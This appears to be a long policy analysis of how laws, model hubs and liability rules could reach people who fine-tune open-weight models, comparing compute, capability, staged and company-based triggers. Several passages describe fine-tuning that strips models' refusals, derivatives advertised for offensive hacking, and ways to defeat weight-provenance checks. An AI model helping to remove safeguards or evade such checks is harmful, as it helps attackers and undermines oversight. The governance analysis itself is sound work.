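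The weights are harder to disguise because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes samples from a model's files and compares them with samples from the same positions in 37 well-known original models. On a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical weights, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A scan takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, one computer could scan a year's 106,000 derivatives in five months.

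The tool picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives in the main test and made no false match in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. These samples are small. If its false-match rate were 2.8%, the tool could still make no errors in 107 comparisons, but it would make nearly 3,000 false matches in 106,000. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

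The tool cannot detect distillation, because a distilled model shares no weights with the model it learned from. It also found no match for a model whose makers had added layers to the original. A determined modifier can defeat three of its four measures by rearranging the weights in a way that doesn't change the model's behavior. Hubs could still use the tool to fill in missing labels and correct careless ones, which are probably far more common than deliberate disguises. It can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, which would help a regulator choose a baseline when a derivative has several parents.

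None of this identifies the person behind the account. For that, the hub would have to verify its uploaders.

### Commercial hosting and incidents

Some modifiers keep the weights private and sell access to the derivative, as Cursor does with its Composer model. They are easy to find because they need customers, but they may not reveal which model they started from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only the model's replies. They send the same short random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and calculate:

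μ = prompts on which both models produce the same next token / all prompts

They repeat this with unrelated models as controls. The test reports a link only if the suspect model's outputs match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match any control's. For instance, the suspect might match the possible parent on 62% of prompts and the closest control on 48%. Chance could plausibly explain that difference over 50 prompts, but not over 1,000.

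Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their test on two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total. It found 80% to 90% of the real links between models, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were correct. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, making it far smaller than the agents that worry regulators. The researchers also assume that the modifier is not trying to evade the test, as does *Stemma* (2026), a newer method for testing deployed models.

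After an attack, investigators may have only the text or code that an agent left behind. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether one model was derived from another, using either such output or queries to the model. Models tend to retain more of their late training data than their early data, so a derivative carries a trace of the order of its parent's training data. The researchers queried more than 40 fine-tuned models. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of matching the parent's training order so closely. But the tests require that training order, and for the most popular open models, probably only their Chinese developers have it.

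Knowing the parent model does not narrow the search much when thousands of people have modified it. If investigators seize the attacker's weights, they can compare them with published derivatives and may find the account that uploaded the closest match, but that account could belong to someone who supplied the attacker unknowingly. Payments and server logs are more likely to lead to the attacker, so a cloud company's customer records may be more useful after an incident than before one.

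### Which modifiers a trigger can reach

| Group | Who can identify them | What a trigger can do |
|---|---|---|
| Named firms | Anyone, from their products and publications | Impose duties on them |
| Named hobbyists | Anyone, from their hub profiles | Impose duties on them, though only light ones are realistic |
| Pseudonymous uploaders | A hub or cloud company, if it holds their real details | Cover the published model, but often not its maker |
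| People who never publish | A cloud company, if they rented chips, or investigators after an incident | Almost nothing before harm occurs |

A regulator can enforce any trigger against named firms and hobbyists within its jurisdiction. Surge AI and the seven-person team of Li and colleagues both published under their own names. When an uploader uses a pseudonym, a capability trigger can still establish that the model is covered, and the hub can withhold it, but the regulator cannot enforce the duties against anyone unless somebody has verified the uploader's identity.

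No capability trigger can reach people who never publish or sell their fine-tuned models, because nobody else can test those models. A compute trigger could reach the few who rent many chips, if cloud companies check their customers. The law may formally apply to the rest, who probably include the most serious attackers, but a regulator would have no way of knowing that they exist.

Registration has the same limits, since an attacker has no reason to register. It would work better if hubs asked for a registration number before publishing a derivative of a highly capable parent model. The authority could check the person's identity once and keep it confidential, so that a security researcher could still publish under a pseudonym. Anyone trying to hide their identity from the authority would then need forged documents, where a new email address is enough today.

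### Acting at hubs and hosts

Hubs can make attackers' work harder without identifying them, because even attackers who never publish anything download what other people publish. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that most people would need a hub to obtain a dangerous open model or a cloud company to run it, and that American law can reach both. Some people would still find copies, but ordinary users would not look for them.

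Hosts matter most for large models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes up 765 gigabytes, according to Pirate Face, and few people own a machine that can run it. A compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B takes 12 gigabytes and fits on one good consumer graphics card. Controls on hosts would therefore miss the compact models that small teams have greatly improved.

Model hubs currently do little to find small actors. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code. In October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that a pseudonymous uploader had advertised for offensive cyber use. Another GLM-5.3 derivative from the same uploader, which also had its refusals removed,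 stayed available to users who accepted a page of conditions.

The usual objection is that copies will survive elsewhere, for example on Pirate Face, which shares models directly between users' computers, requires no account to download them and advertises that there is "no single host to shut down". Pirate Face currently accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face, so if Hugging Face tested a capable derivative and declined to publish it, the model would stay off Pirate Face too. Removing the model a week after publication might be too late. Testing before publication will lose this advantage if Pirate Face carries out its plan to let people publish directly.

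Hubs and hosts abroad are harder to deal with. MacCarthy considers them the real gap in enforcement and recommends cooperation with China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights but has not done so. He adds that China's online identity checks would probably allow the authorities to trace people who misused models there. That helps a European or American regulator only if the Chinese authorities share what they know.

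Hubs and hosts may also remove too much. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. About 70% of new derivatives come from Chinese models, so a cautious hub might remove most of what it hosts, regardless of the models' capabilities. Something similar happened with closed models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to access two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

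A model hub that faces a penalty for every dangerous model it misses, but none for removing harmless ones, has an incentive to remove too many. A narrower rule could let the hub briefly withhold a derivative on suspicion but require a test result before permanent removal. The uploader would receive reasons and a quick appeal. In the United States, the Constitution may also require such protections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

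## What small actors could be held responsible for

A regulator that knows who made a derivative still has to show that the person broke a duty, and a victim has to show that the person owes compensation. In Europe, someone who publishes a dangerous derivative for free has usually broken no specific AI rule and may owe nothing even if the model hurts somebody.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

A modifier has duties under the Act only if they count as a provider, which in the Commission's view normally means using more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The modifier must also place the derivative on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply can be commercial, as when a company gives weights away to attract customers. A student who uploads a weekend project is probably not acting commercially.

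The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when it is first uploaded to a public hub, and it treats the uploader, not the hub, as the provider. If several people build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them. A company also places a model on the market, even without publishing it, if it uses the model for internal work that is essential to a service it sells or that affects people's rights. Providers outside the EU have the same duties and must normally appoint a representative inside it.

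Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. For a modifier, both cover only the data used in the modification, and neither would show whether the modified model can break into a computer.

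A licence qualifies only if it lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Licences that limit use to research or charge companies with more than a certain number of users do not qualify. The modifier may still sell optional support.

The exemption does not apply if the derivative is a systemic-risk model. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whatever the licence. The Act therefore requires open-source modifiers to test for dangerous capabilities only if their models are among the most advanced.

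The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover of up to €500 million, including one with ten employees. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it may reduce the fine if the provider has kept its commitments under the code of practice. The Commission's recent enforcement has involved much larger companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

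Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, interpret the Act more broadly than the Commission does. They would normally treat someone who trains away a model's refusals as a provider, however little compute the training used, because the change raises the risk. The Court of Justice could agree with them, but until it rules, the Commission's narrower interpretation will apply in most cases because only the Commission enforces these duties.

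### Product liability

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 8 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer.

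Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It makes the product riskier, adds a new danger or alters the kind of harm the product can do.

This is close to a capability trigger based on change from the original, and does not depend on compute. A company that cheaply trained a modest programming model into an effective hacking agent could meet both conditions. The Commission says its guidelines on the AI Act do not apply to liability law, so a modifier cannot simply rely on the one-third rule. Hacker and Holweg want both laws to use the same definition, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer, but they would base that definition on risk as well as compute.

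A modifier might escape the first condition because the original developer was careful. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking before releasing it, so someone who later did the same could argue that OpenAI had foreseen the change.

People who fine-tune a model might also escape liability by arguing that their changes were not "outside the manufacturer's control". The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it, and an open licence authorises people to modify the model. If courts accepted this argument, upstream developers could remain liable for what strangers did to their models, which is what supporters of open weights feared from SB 1047. But the directive's introductory notes say that merely making a connection between products possible does not count as consent, which suggests a narrower reading, at least for such connections.

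Most hobbyists fall outside the European Union's Product Liability Directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository does not count as commercial activity, but charging for it does, and so does requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds a hobbyist's free fine-tuned model into a product it sells, the company rather than the hobbyist is liable for a defect in the model. A court may still have to decide whether published weights count as open-source software when the training data is secret.

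The directive also limits claims against companies. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work. If an attacker wipes a company's servers, the company gets nothing. A patient injured because of an attack on a hospital might have a claim, but would have to show that the derivative was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Following a criminal's instructions does not obviously make a model defective. The case for a defect is stronger if an agent attacks strangers without being told to.

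Where a claim fits, the directive helps the victim. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect once the victim shows it is likely. A disclaimer on the model's web page does not remove liability. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product the modification did not affect. This will be hard after fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour on tasks very different from those in the training data.

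### Negligence

Negligence law can cover some of the people and losses that the directive leaves out, including hobbyists and damage to businesses. The rules differ between countries, but Hacker and Holweg expect courts to ask whether each person took reasonable precautions given their control over the model. Small firms are not held to a lower standard just because they are small. The victim usually has to prove carelessness, which is difficult when several people have worked on a model. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that was meant to make such claims easier.

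Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility by running the original model and the modified model on the same test. If only the modified model produces the harmful behaviour, the modifier is liable. If both models produce it, the original developer is liable, but if the modification made an existing problem worse, both parties may be liable.

Training raised the CyberGym score of Li and colleagues' most improved model fivefold, so by this comparison the modifiers would be mainly responsible. If somebody had trained a copy of GLM-5.3 only to write in a friendlier tone, Z.ai would be responsible. This holds only if releasing such a model was careless, which a victim would have to prove.

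Learning of a problem can also create a duty to act. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions that its software had generated. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once it knew of a violation. Hacker and Holweg think courts will apply the same principle to people who fine-tune models. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model and then ignores credible reports that it attacks other systems would have a weak defense against liability.

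### Licence terms as private rules

An upstream developer can use a model's licence to impose duties that no legislature has enacted. For example, the licence could require a security review before anyone publishes a derivative trained for offensive hacking. This would be a private trigger based on the purpose of the training. It could apply in any country, which is useful when most new derivatives come from Chinese models and most proposed rules are European or American.

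A developer can include such a clause without losing the EU's open-source exemption. The European Commission accepts terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. It also accepts reasonable checks on users' identity.

Licence terms are hard to enforce because normally only the developer can do so, and it must first discover the breach, identify the modifier and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. If it does not, the terms may bind only people who agreed to them, not someone who got a copy from a friend. A named company will probably comply because its customers and investors read licences, but an attacker has no reason to comply.

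### Crossing a line without testing for it

Someone who fine-tunes a model and never tests its cyber skill may not know that it has crossed a legal threshold. Whether that person is at fault depends on whether they should have tested it. A well-known American formula, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, treats leaving out a precaution as careless if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. In the earlier screening example, 10 of 100,000 derivatives were dangerous. Suppose one dangerous model in ten leads to a loss of $1 million that a test would have prevented. For an average modifier, P × L is then $10. This is less than B, which is $37 for a 20-task screen, so skipping the screen is not careless.

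But a modifier who trained on security or agent tasks should run the screen. In the same example, 6 of the 5,000 derivatives in that group were dangerous, so P × L is $120. A $20,000 expert assessment would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded about $170 million. These inputs are invented, but the method shows why a modifier's choice of training data should affect how much testing the law requires.

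A strict duty applies to any derivative above the threshold, so regulators don't have to establish what its maker knew, and makers gain nothing by not testing. EU product liability is close to strict. It excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, judged by the most advanced knowledge available rather than by what the manufacturer knew. But if a strict duty carried heavy penalties, a student would have to pay for a test or gamble that the model is below the threshold. A strict duty is easier to defend when it requires little, such as registering the model.

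A "reason to believe" standard would hold modifiers responsible if facts they knew should have prompted them to test the model. A legislature could list such facts, for example a training set full of exploits, a parent model already near the threshold, or a large jump on a related benchmark. This standard is better than requiring actual knowledge, which would reward people for not testing, but it would still miss some modified models. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's cyber skill as emergent, and a modifier whose model gained such a skill from training on ordinary software tasks might have had no warning.

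The authority could instead do the testing and notify the modifier, whose duties would begin then. This is the fairest arrangement for people who could not have known, and it resembles the rule in the Google case. The AI Office already has a related power over providers, according to Lawfare. It can request information and fine those who fail to respond. But few modifiers are providers, and other people may have copied the weights before the notice arrives. The modifier can still take down the original upload, stop releasing updates and hand over training records.

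A safe harbour gives modifiers clearer instructions. Anyone who ran a standard test and passed would avoid penalties, unless they had another reason to think the model dangerous. Hacker and Holweg say that following an established code can already serve as evidence of reasonable care. The standard test could be the 20-task screen described earlier. A model exactly at a 50% threshold would pass that screen by luck about 2% of the time.

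A dishonest modifier could improve those odds by repeating the test. With ten separate sets of tasks, the chance of at least one lucky pass rises to about 19%, so the law would have to count every attempt or have a neutral service run the test once. In the EU, a safe harbour could protect modifiers from fines but not from product liability, because EU law forbids national laws that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

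For most small modifiers, a "reason to believe" standard combined with a safe harbour seems the best of these options. It would require nothing of someone who adapts a weak model to summarise documents, and someone who trains a model on exploits would know which test to run and what legal protection passing it would give.

### Control, money and bad actors

These choices reflect a dispute about who should answer for a harm that several people contributed to. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that each should answer for the decisions they controlled. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and compares AI to it. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws, but not for a website that a fraudster builds with it. For AI, model developers would answer for testing and release, hubs for showing where a model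 came from, product builders for what an agent is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse.

This principle supports giving modifiers some duties, since only they choose the extra training data and decide whether to publish the result. It also limits those duties, because a modifier cannot supervise strangers who download the model. Hacker and Holweg give an economic reason to put more of the burden on the original developer, who can often fix a problem more cheaply than a thousand modifiers can. That reasoning applies well to flaws in the original model but poorly to skills that a modifier added later.

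A modifier who controls a model may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a $500 precaution would cut the chance of a $10 million loss by one in 1,000, which is worth $10,000 to society. A modifier with only $10,000 to lose would save just $10 in expected liability, and so has little financial reason to take the precaution. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for people with little money. Compulsory insurance would help, though an insurer would probably want test results before setting a price, and the cost could drive hobbyists away. The EU directive lets member states use special schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate victims when a liable person is insolvent.

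Critics also object that rules for modifiers burden honest people and miss malicious ones. This is largely true of attackers who train in private and cannot be traced, but less true of accidents, which honest people can cause, and of attackers who download what honest people publish. The objection is strongest against time-consuming or expensive duties. Naming the parent model takes an honest modifier a few minutes, so requiring it can be worthwhile even if it catches no criminals.

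Weak rules for modifiers could also make upstream developers less careful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI, a specialist adapts it, and the two agree in advance how to share the revenue. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard would, because the developer can rely on the specialist to reach the minimum.

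In a simplified example with invented numbers, the developer supplies 6 units of safety without regulation and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 8. A new rule then makes the specialist responsible for bringing the total to 7. The developer cuts its contribution to 3 and the specialist adds 4, so the product complies but is less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both parties can prevent this and benefit both.

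This result applies better to companies with a commercial agreement than to open weights. Moonshot shares no revenue with a stranger who downloads Kimi K3, so it has less reason to adjust its safety spending to that person's duties. An upstream developer could still use modifiers' duties as an excuse to do less on safety, which is a reason not to regulate modifiers alone.

### What open-source developers changed in California

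California's lawmakers faced a similar problem of assigning responsibility in the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), a 2025 law about children's ages. It requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. That is practical for Apple or Microsoft, but Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many versions of Linux, a free operating system, come from volunteers and have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for a whole product when they had only contributed code to it.

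After developers objected, legislators revised the rules through a second bill, AB 1856. It clarifies that the duties apply to finished operating systems and consumer apps, not software components. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that open-source developers should have duties that match what they know and control, rather than a full exemption from regulation.

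The distinction between components and finished products could carry over to AI. Someone who contributes a training environment or a few lines of code should not be responsible for every agent that others train with them. The licence exemption would not carry over, because nearly all open derivatives come with permission to copy and modify, and exempting them would leave a trigger for modifiers with almost nobody to regulate.

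Slater also mentions the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The Act largely excludes non-commercial open-source software but has lighter duties for "stewards", certain organisations that support such software. A law on derivative models could use a similar category for hubs or for foundations that maintain popular models.

### Free speech and permission to publish

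In the United States, a rule that made modifiers get permission before publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication in advance rather than penalise it afterwards.

Opponents of such rules rely on a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, but needed the State Department's permission, which it refused. According to Lawfare, a district court ruled that both the paper and the program's source code were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Opponents argue that if code is speech, model weights are too. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a second argument, that AI outputs are expressive and so have the same protection as other speech.

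Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the constitutional objection to SB 1047 "quite weak", though its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) goes further and argues that weights should have no First Amendment protection. The Bernstein ruling offers some support for treating weights differently from source code. The court compared source code to mathematical and musical notation because people can read it, whereas nobody can learn what an author meant by reading a trillion weights.

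That does not settle the matter, because people also publish weights to share research and let others study them. Vagle wants free-speech protections in any licensing system. For derivatives, these could include a published standard, a decision within days, a quick appeal to a court, and a requirement that the government prove a model is dangerous rather than the modifier prove it is safe. That requirement would matter most near a capability threshold, where a 40-task test often cannot show which side a model is on.

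The First Amendment risk also depends on the duty imposed. Requiring a licence to publish is the most vulnerable to challenge, because it stops publication until an official agrees. Requiring compensation after an injury is much less vulnerable, and ordinary negligence law already does this. Requiring people who modify a model to register or describe their changes falls in between, because it compels them to provide information but does not prevent them from publishing. A hub that refuses a model under its own rules raises no First Amendment problem unless officials pressured it to refuse, because the amendment restricts only the government.

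## Mixed triggers and alternatives, compared on the same cases

Because compute and capability triggers have different weaknesses, some scholars have proposed combining them. Others would leave modifiers alone and regulate somebody else.

### The staged test

The staged test that Williams and colleagues would hold in reserve has three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
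2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, did the modifier have any other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk? If so, the duties apply.

The test starts with the original model because Williams and colleagues want rules for modifiers to support the upstream rules, not to bring new models under the law. They would also consider exempting derivatives of a model if its developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

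This starting point would exempt the developers of some capable agents. If the upstream rules began at 10^25 FLOP, they would not cover Qwen3-32B, so the team that turned it into DeepSWE-Preview would have no duties, however capable the agent was. Yet Williams and colleagues accept that, in theory, someone could improve a less advanced model enough to make it unacceptably dangerous.

For the third question, a regulator could list signs that a change might be risky. Williams and colleagues suggest looking for a warning from the upstream developer, a significant gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a substantial amount of compute. They would set the compute line very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold that decides which original models the law regulates. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the line would be 10^24 FLOP. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, it would not rise with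 the size of the original model. The DeepSWE run used less than 2% of the compute needed to reach this line, so agentic fine-tuners would mostly come under the law because of the other signs.

A modifier who met the test would have to register the change with an authority. They would also have to show either that the change had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, perhaps because the original safety case still held, or that they had reduced the risk by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment.

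Reducing the risk in these ways is hardly possible once the weights are public, because other people can remove the safeguards and nobody can confine the copies. In practice, a modifier who had made an open model unacceptably dangerous would have to keep the weights private. The duty would then work much like a ban on publication and raise the same free-speech problems in the United States.

### The hybrid legal test

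Hacker and Holweg designed their test to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider under the EU AI Act. They considered presuming that every fine-tuned model was substantially different unless thorough testing showed otherwise. That would fit the Act's focus on risk but overburden small firms. They also considered relying on compute alone, which would be simple but miss small changes with large effects. As an example, they cite emergent misalignment, in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly.

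Their compromise, which they call "compute and consequence scanning", works as follows:

1. The modifier calculates the compute used. If it exceeds one third of the original model's training compute, the modifier is a provider unless there is extensive evidence that the change was not substantial.
2. If the compute is lower, the modifier scans for consequences. This means listing how the modified model could fail or cause harm, and to whom. The method comes from engineering, where it ranks possible failures by their severity, their likelihood and how easily someone would detect them.
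3. If the scan reveals a major risk from the modification, the modifier is a provider despite the low compute.
4. The duties depend on the type of risk. The Act's heaviest duties apply only if the change affects systemic risks.

Either compute or consequences can be enough to meet the test, so it also covers changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to the files of a nuclear safety agency might make someone a provider, though connecting it to an ordinary company archive normally would not. Light fine-tuning would usually be exempt, unless the training data contained hate speech.

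The test is stricter about reinforcement learning. Hacker and Holweg say that reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback generally changes a model substantially. They would treat the modifier as a provider unless a scan, and typically further tests, showed that the risks had stayed stable. The same reasoning would cover most agentic fine-tuning, which uses automatic checks instead of feedback. The makers of a coding agent also could not argue that it was too specialised to count as a general-purpose model. The AI Office suggested this exception for models that can only write code, but Hacker and Holweg reject it because code runs everything from trading systems to medical devices.

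A modifier can do the scan before training at little cost. But the scan finds only the risks that someone thinks of, and a small team could easily overlook an emergent skill like the one Z.ai reported in GLM-5.3.

Hacker and Holweg would also ignore a modification that increased one risk but reduced several others, if those others mattered most for the model's intended purpose. This works better for a product under its maker's control than for published weights, because an attacker could download a security firm's model even if the firm said it was for defenders.

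They recognise that full provider duties would be too much for many modifiers and propose an intermediate set of duties. Modifiers who make a substantial change would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change, while those who make a minor one would only analyse the consequences internally and keep records. Small firms could use templates and follow an established code of practice.

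### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute should be used only to select models for closer examination. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards each model needs.

They reason that compute is only loosely connected to risk. More compute generally improves a model's predictions of its training data, which tends to make the model more capable and, in turn, more dangerous, but each link is imperfect. They therefore argue that such a crude measure should trigger only inexpensive duties, such as notifying the regulator and running tests. A developer might take precautions in the meantime but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment. Bommasani and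 colleagues also conclude that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a first filter.

Heim and Koessler would not count the compute used for fine-tuning, because in 2024 it was usually about 1% of the compute used for the main training run, and because they thought it impractical to recalculate the total every time someone fine-tuned a model. The first reason is now weaker. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, released later in 2024.

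As Heim and Koessler describe it, the filter selects original models but not the people who modify them. To extend it to modifiers, a regulator would have to decide whose compute to count. Counting only the modifier's would miss agentic fine-tuning that uses little compute, unless the threshold was very low. Counting the original developer's would select every derivative of a large model for testing, including those that changed only its writing style.

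### Regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, whatever models they build. Its example trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. That threshold is about 36,000 times the cost of renting the chips that trained DeepSWE-Preview.

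One argument for company-based rules is that AI companies resemble banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole business operates. A company-based rule can cover a developer that guards a dangerous algorithm badly or fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, while a model-based rule may not. The company's duties also do not depend on when a modified model becomes a new one.

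Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability triggers because they give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. This objection applies at least as strongly to small modifiers, who can often avoid learning that they have crossed a threshold by not testing their models.

They consider it an advantage that their trigger leaves out small firms, because this spares start-ups the cost of compliance and lets regulators concentrate their limited expertise on the companies at the frontier. They admit that the trigger would cover too little if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say of the remaining risks that "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and worry that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. They are also cautiously open to a separate trigger for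 any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, which could apply to a modifier.

The spread they describe is already under way in cybersecurity, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also caution against using general measures of company size, such as headcount, because a fairly small developer like DeepSeek can build an influential model. Spending on AI research is a better measure, but a frugal developer could still fall below the threshold.

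### Leaving the duty with the upstream developer

Another option is to put the whole duty on the upstream developer, who can act once on behalf of everyone who later modifies the model. Williams and colleagues would start with upstream rules but think some modifiers may eventually need duties too.

Some of the upstream duties they list, such as vetting modifiers and monitoring what they do, depend on controlling access to the model. Others can still work for open models. The developer can test the model before release, with a margin for later gains in capability, and publish licence terms and safety information with the weights.

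In the United States, the maker of a food additive must tell food producers how to use it safely. An AI developer could similarly state that its safety case holds for ordinary fine-tuning but not for training on exploits, so modifiers would know when they needed to do more testing. In Europe, food businesses must be able to name their suppliers and the businesses they supply. Under a similar rule for AI, modifiers could easily record which model they started from, but a developer that publishes weights cannot list everyone who downloaded them.

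Under upstream rules alone, the regulator could not act directly against a modifier who made a model dangerous. Williams and colleagues also point out that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning the parent company was not allowed to do. The law could prevent this by holding whoever controls both companies responsible, but that would not help when the modifier has no connection to the developer.

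### Four modifiers, one original model

To compare the designs, suppose each applies to the same four modifiers, who start from an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and completes 45% of the tasks on a cyber test.

- A hobbyist trains the model to write in a friendlier style and publishes the result for free. Its cyber score stays at 45%.
- A start-up uses reinforcement learning to make a coding agent, which it sells. The agent's cyber score rises to 53%, although nobody intended this.
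- A security firm trains the model to find software vulnerabilities and publishes the weights. The score rises to 70%.
- An unknown person trains an identical vulnerability-finding model and tells nobody.

The start-up, the firm and the unknown person each use 10^22 FLOP. The fixed capability trigger is a score of 60%, and the relative trigger is a gain of 10 points over the original model. Meeting either trigger imposes the two duties from the staged test. As estimated earlier, a 380-task cyber test costs about $700 and an expert assessment about $20,000. Under the compute filter, the original model's compute determines which derivatives need testing, and a score of 60% on that test imposes the same two duties.

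Each cell shows whether the modifier has a duty, when they would know they have it, and what it would cost them. "On paper" means the duty exists but nobody can enforce it without finding the modifier.

| Design | Hobbyist | Start-up | Security firm | Unknown person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third compute rule | No; before training; $0 | No; before training; $0 | No; before training; $0 | No; before training; $0 |
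| Fixed capability level | No; before training; $0 | No; after testing; $700 | Yes; after testing; $21,000 | On paper; after testing; $0 if never found |
| Gain over the original | No; before training; $0 | Probably not; after testing both models; $1,400 | Yes; after testing both models; $21,000 | On paper; after testing both models; $0 if never found |
| Staged test | No; before training; $0 | Unclear; after its own coding tests; $0 to $20,000 | Yes; before training; $20,000 | On paper; before training; $0 if never found |
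| Hybrid legal test | No; after a short scan; an hour's work | Yes, unless tests show stable risks; before training; $700 to $20,000 | Yes; before training; $20,000 | No, if the model is never on the market; before training; $0 |
| Compute filter, then tests | Test only; before training; $700 | Test only; before training; $700 | Yes; test known before training, other duties after it; $21,000 | On paper; before training; $0 if never found |
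| Large companies only | No; at once; $0 | No; at once; $0 | No; at once; $0 | No; at once; $0 |
| Upstream developer only | No; at once; $0 | No; at once; $0 | No; at once; $0 | No; at once; $0 |

### Why the answers differ

The designs differ most in how they treat the start-up, because nobody knows in advance whether training a coding agent will also make it better at hacking. The hybrid test requires the start-up to show that the risks are stable. The staged test applies only if the start-up has a reason for concern, and it is unclear whether a large gain in ordinary programming counts as a reason. A regulator could specify whether programming is a task used in high-risk fields, but if it is, nearly every successful coding agent would meet the test.

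Both capability triggers spare the start-up if the measurements are accurate, but the relative trigger is more prone to error. On a 380-task test, a model with a true score of 53% would reach 60% by luck less than 1% of the time. It would appear to have gained at least 10 points almost 30% of the time, because the original model's score is uncertain too. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce this error.

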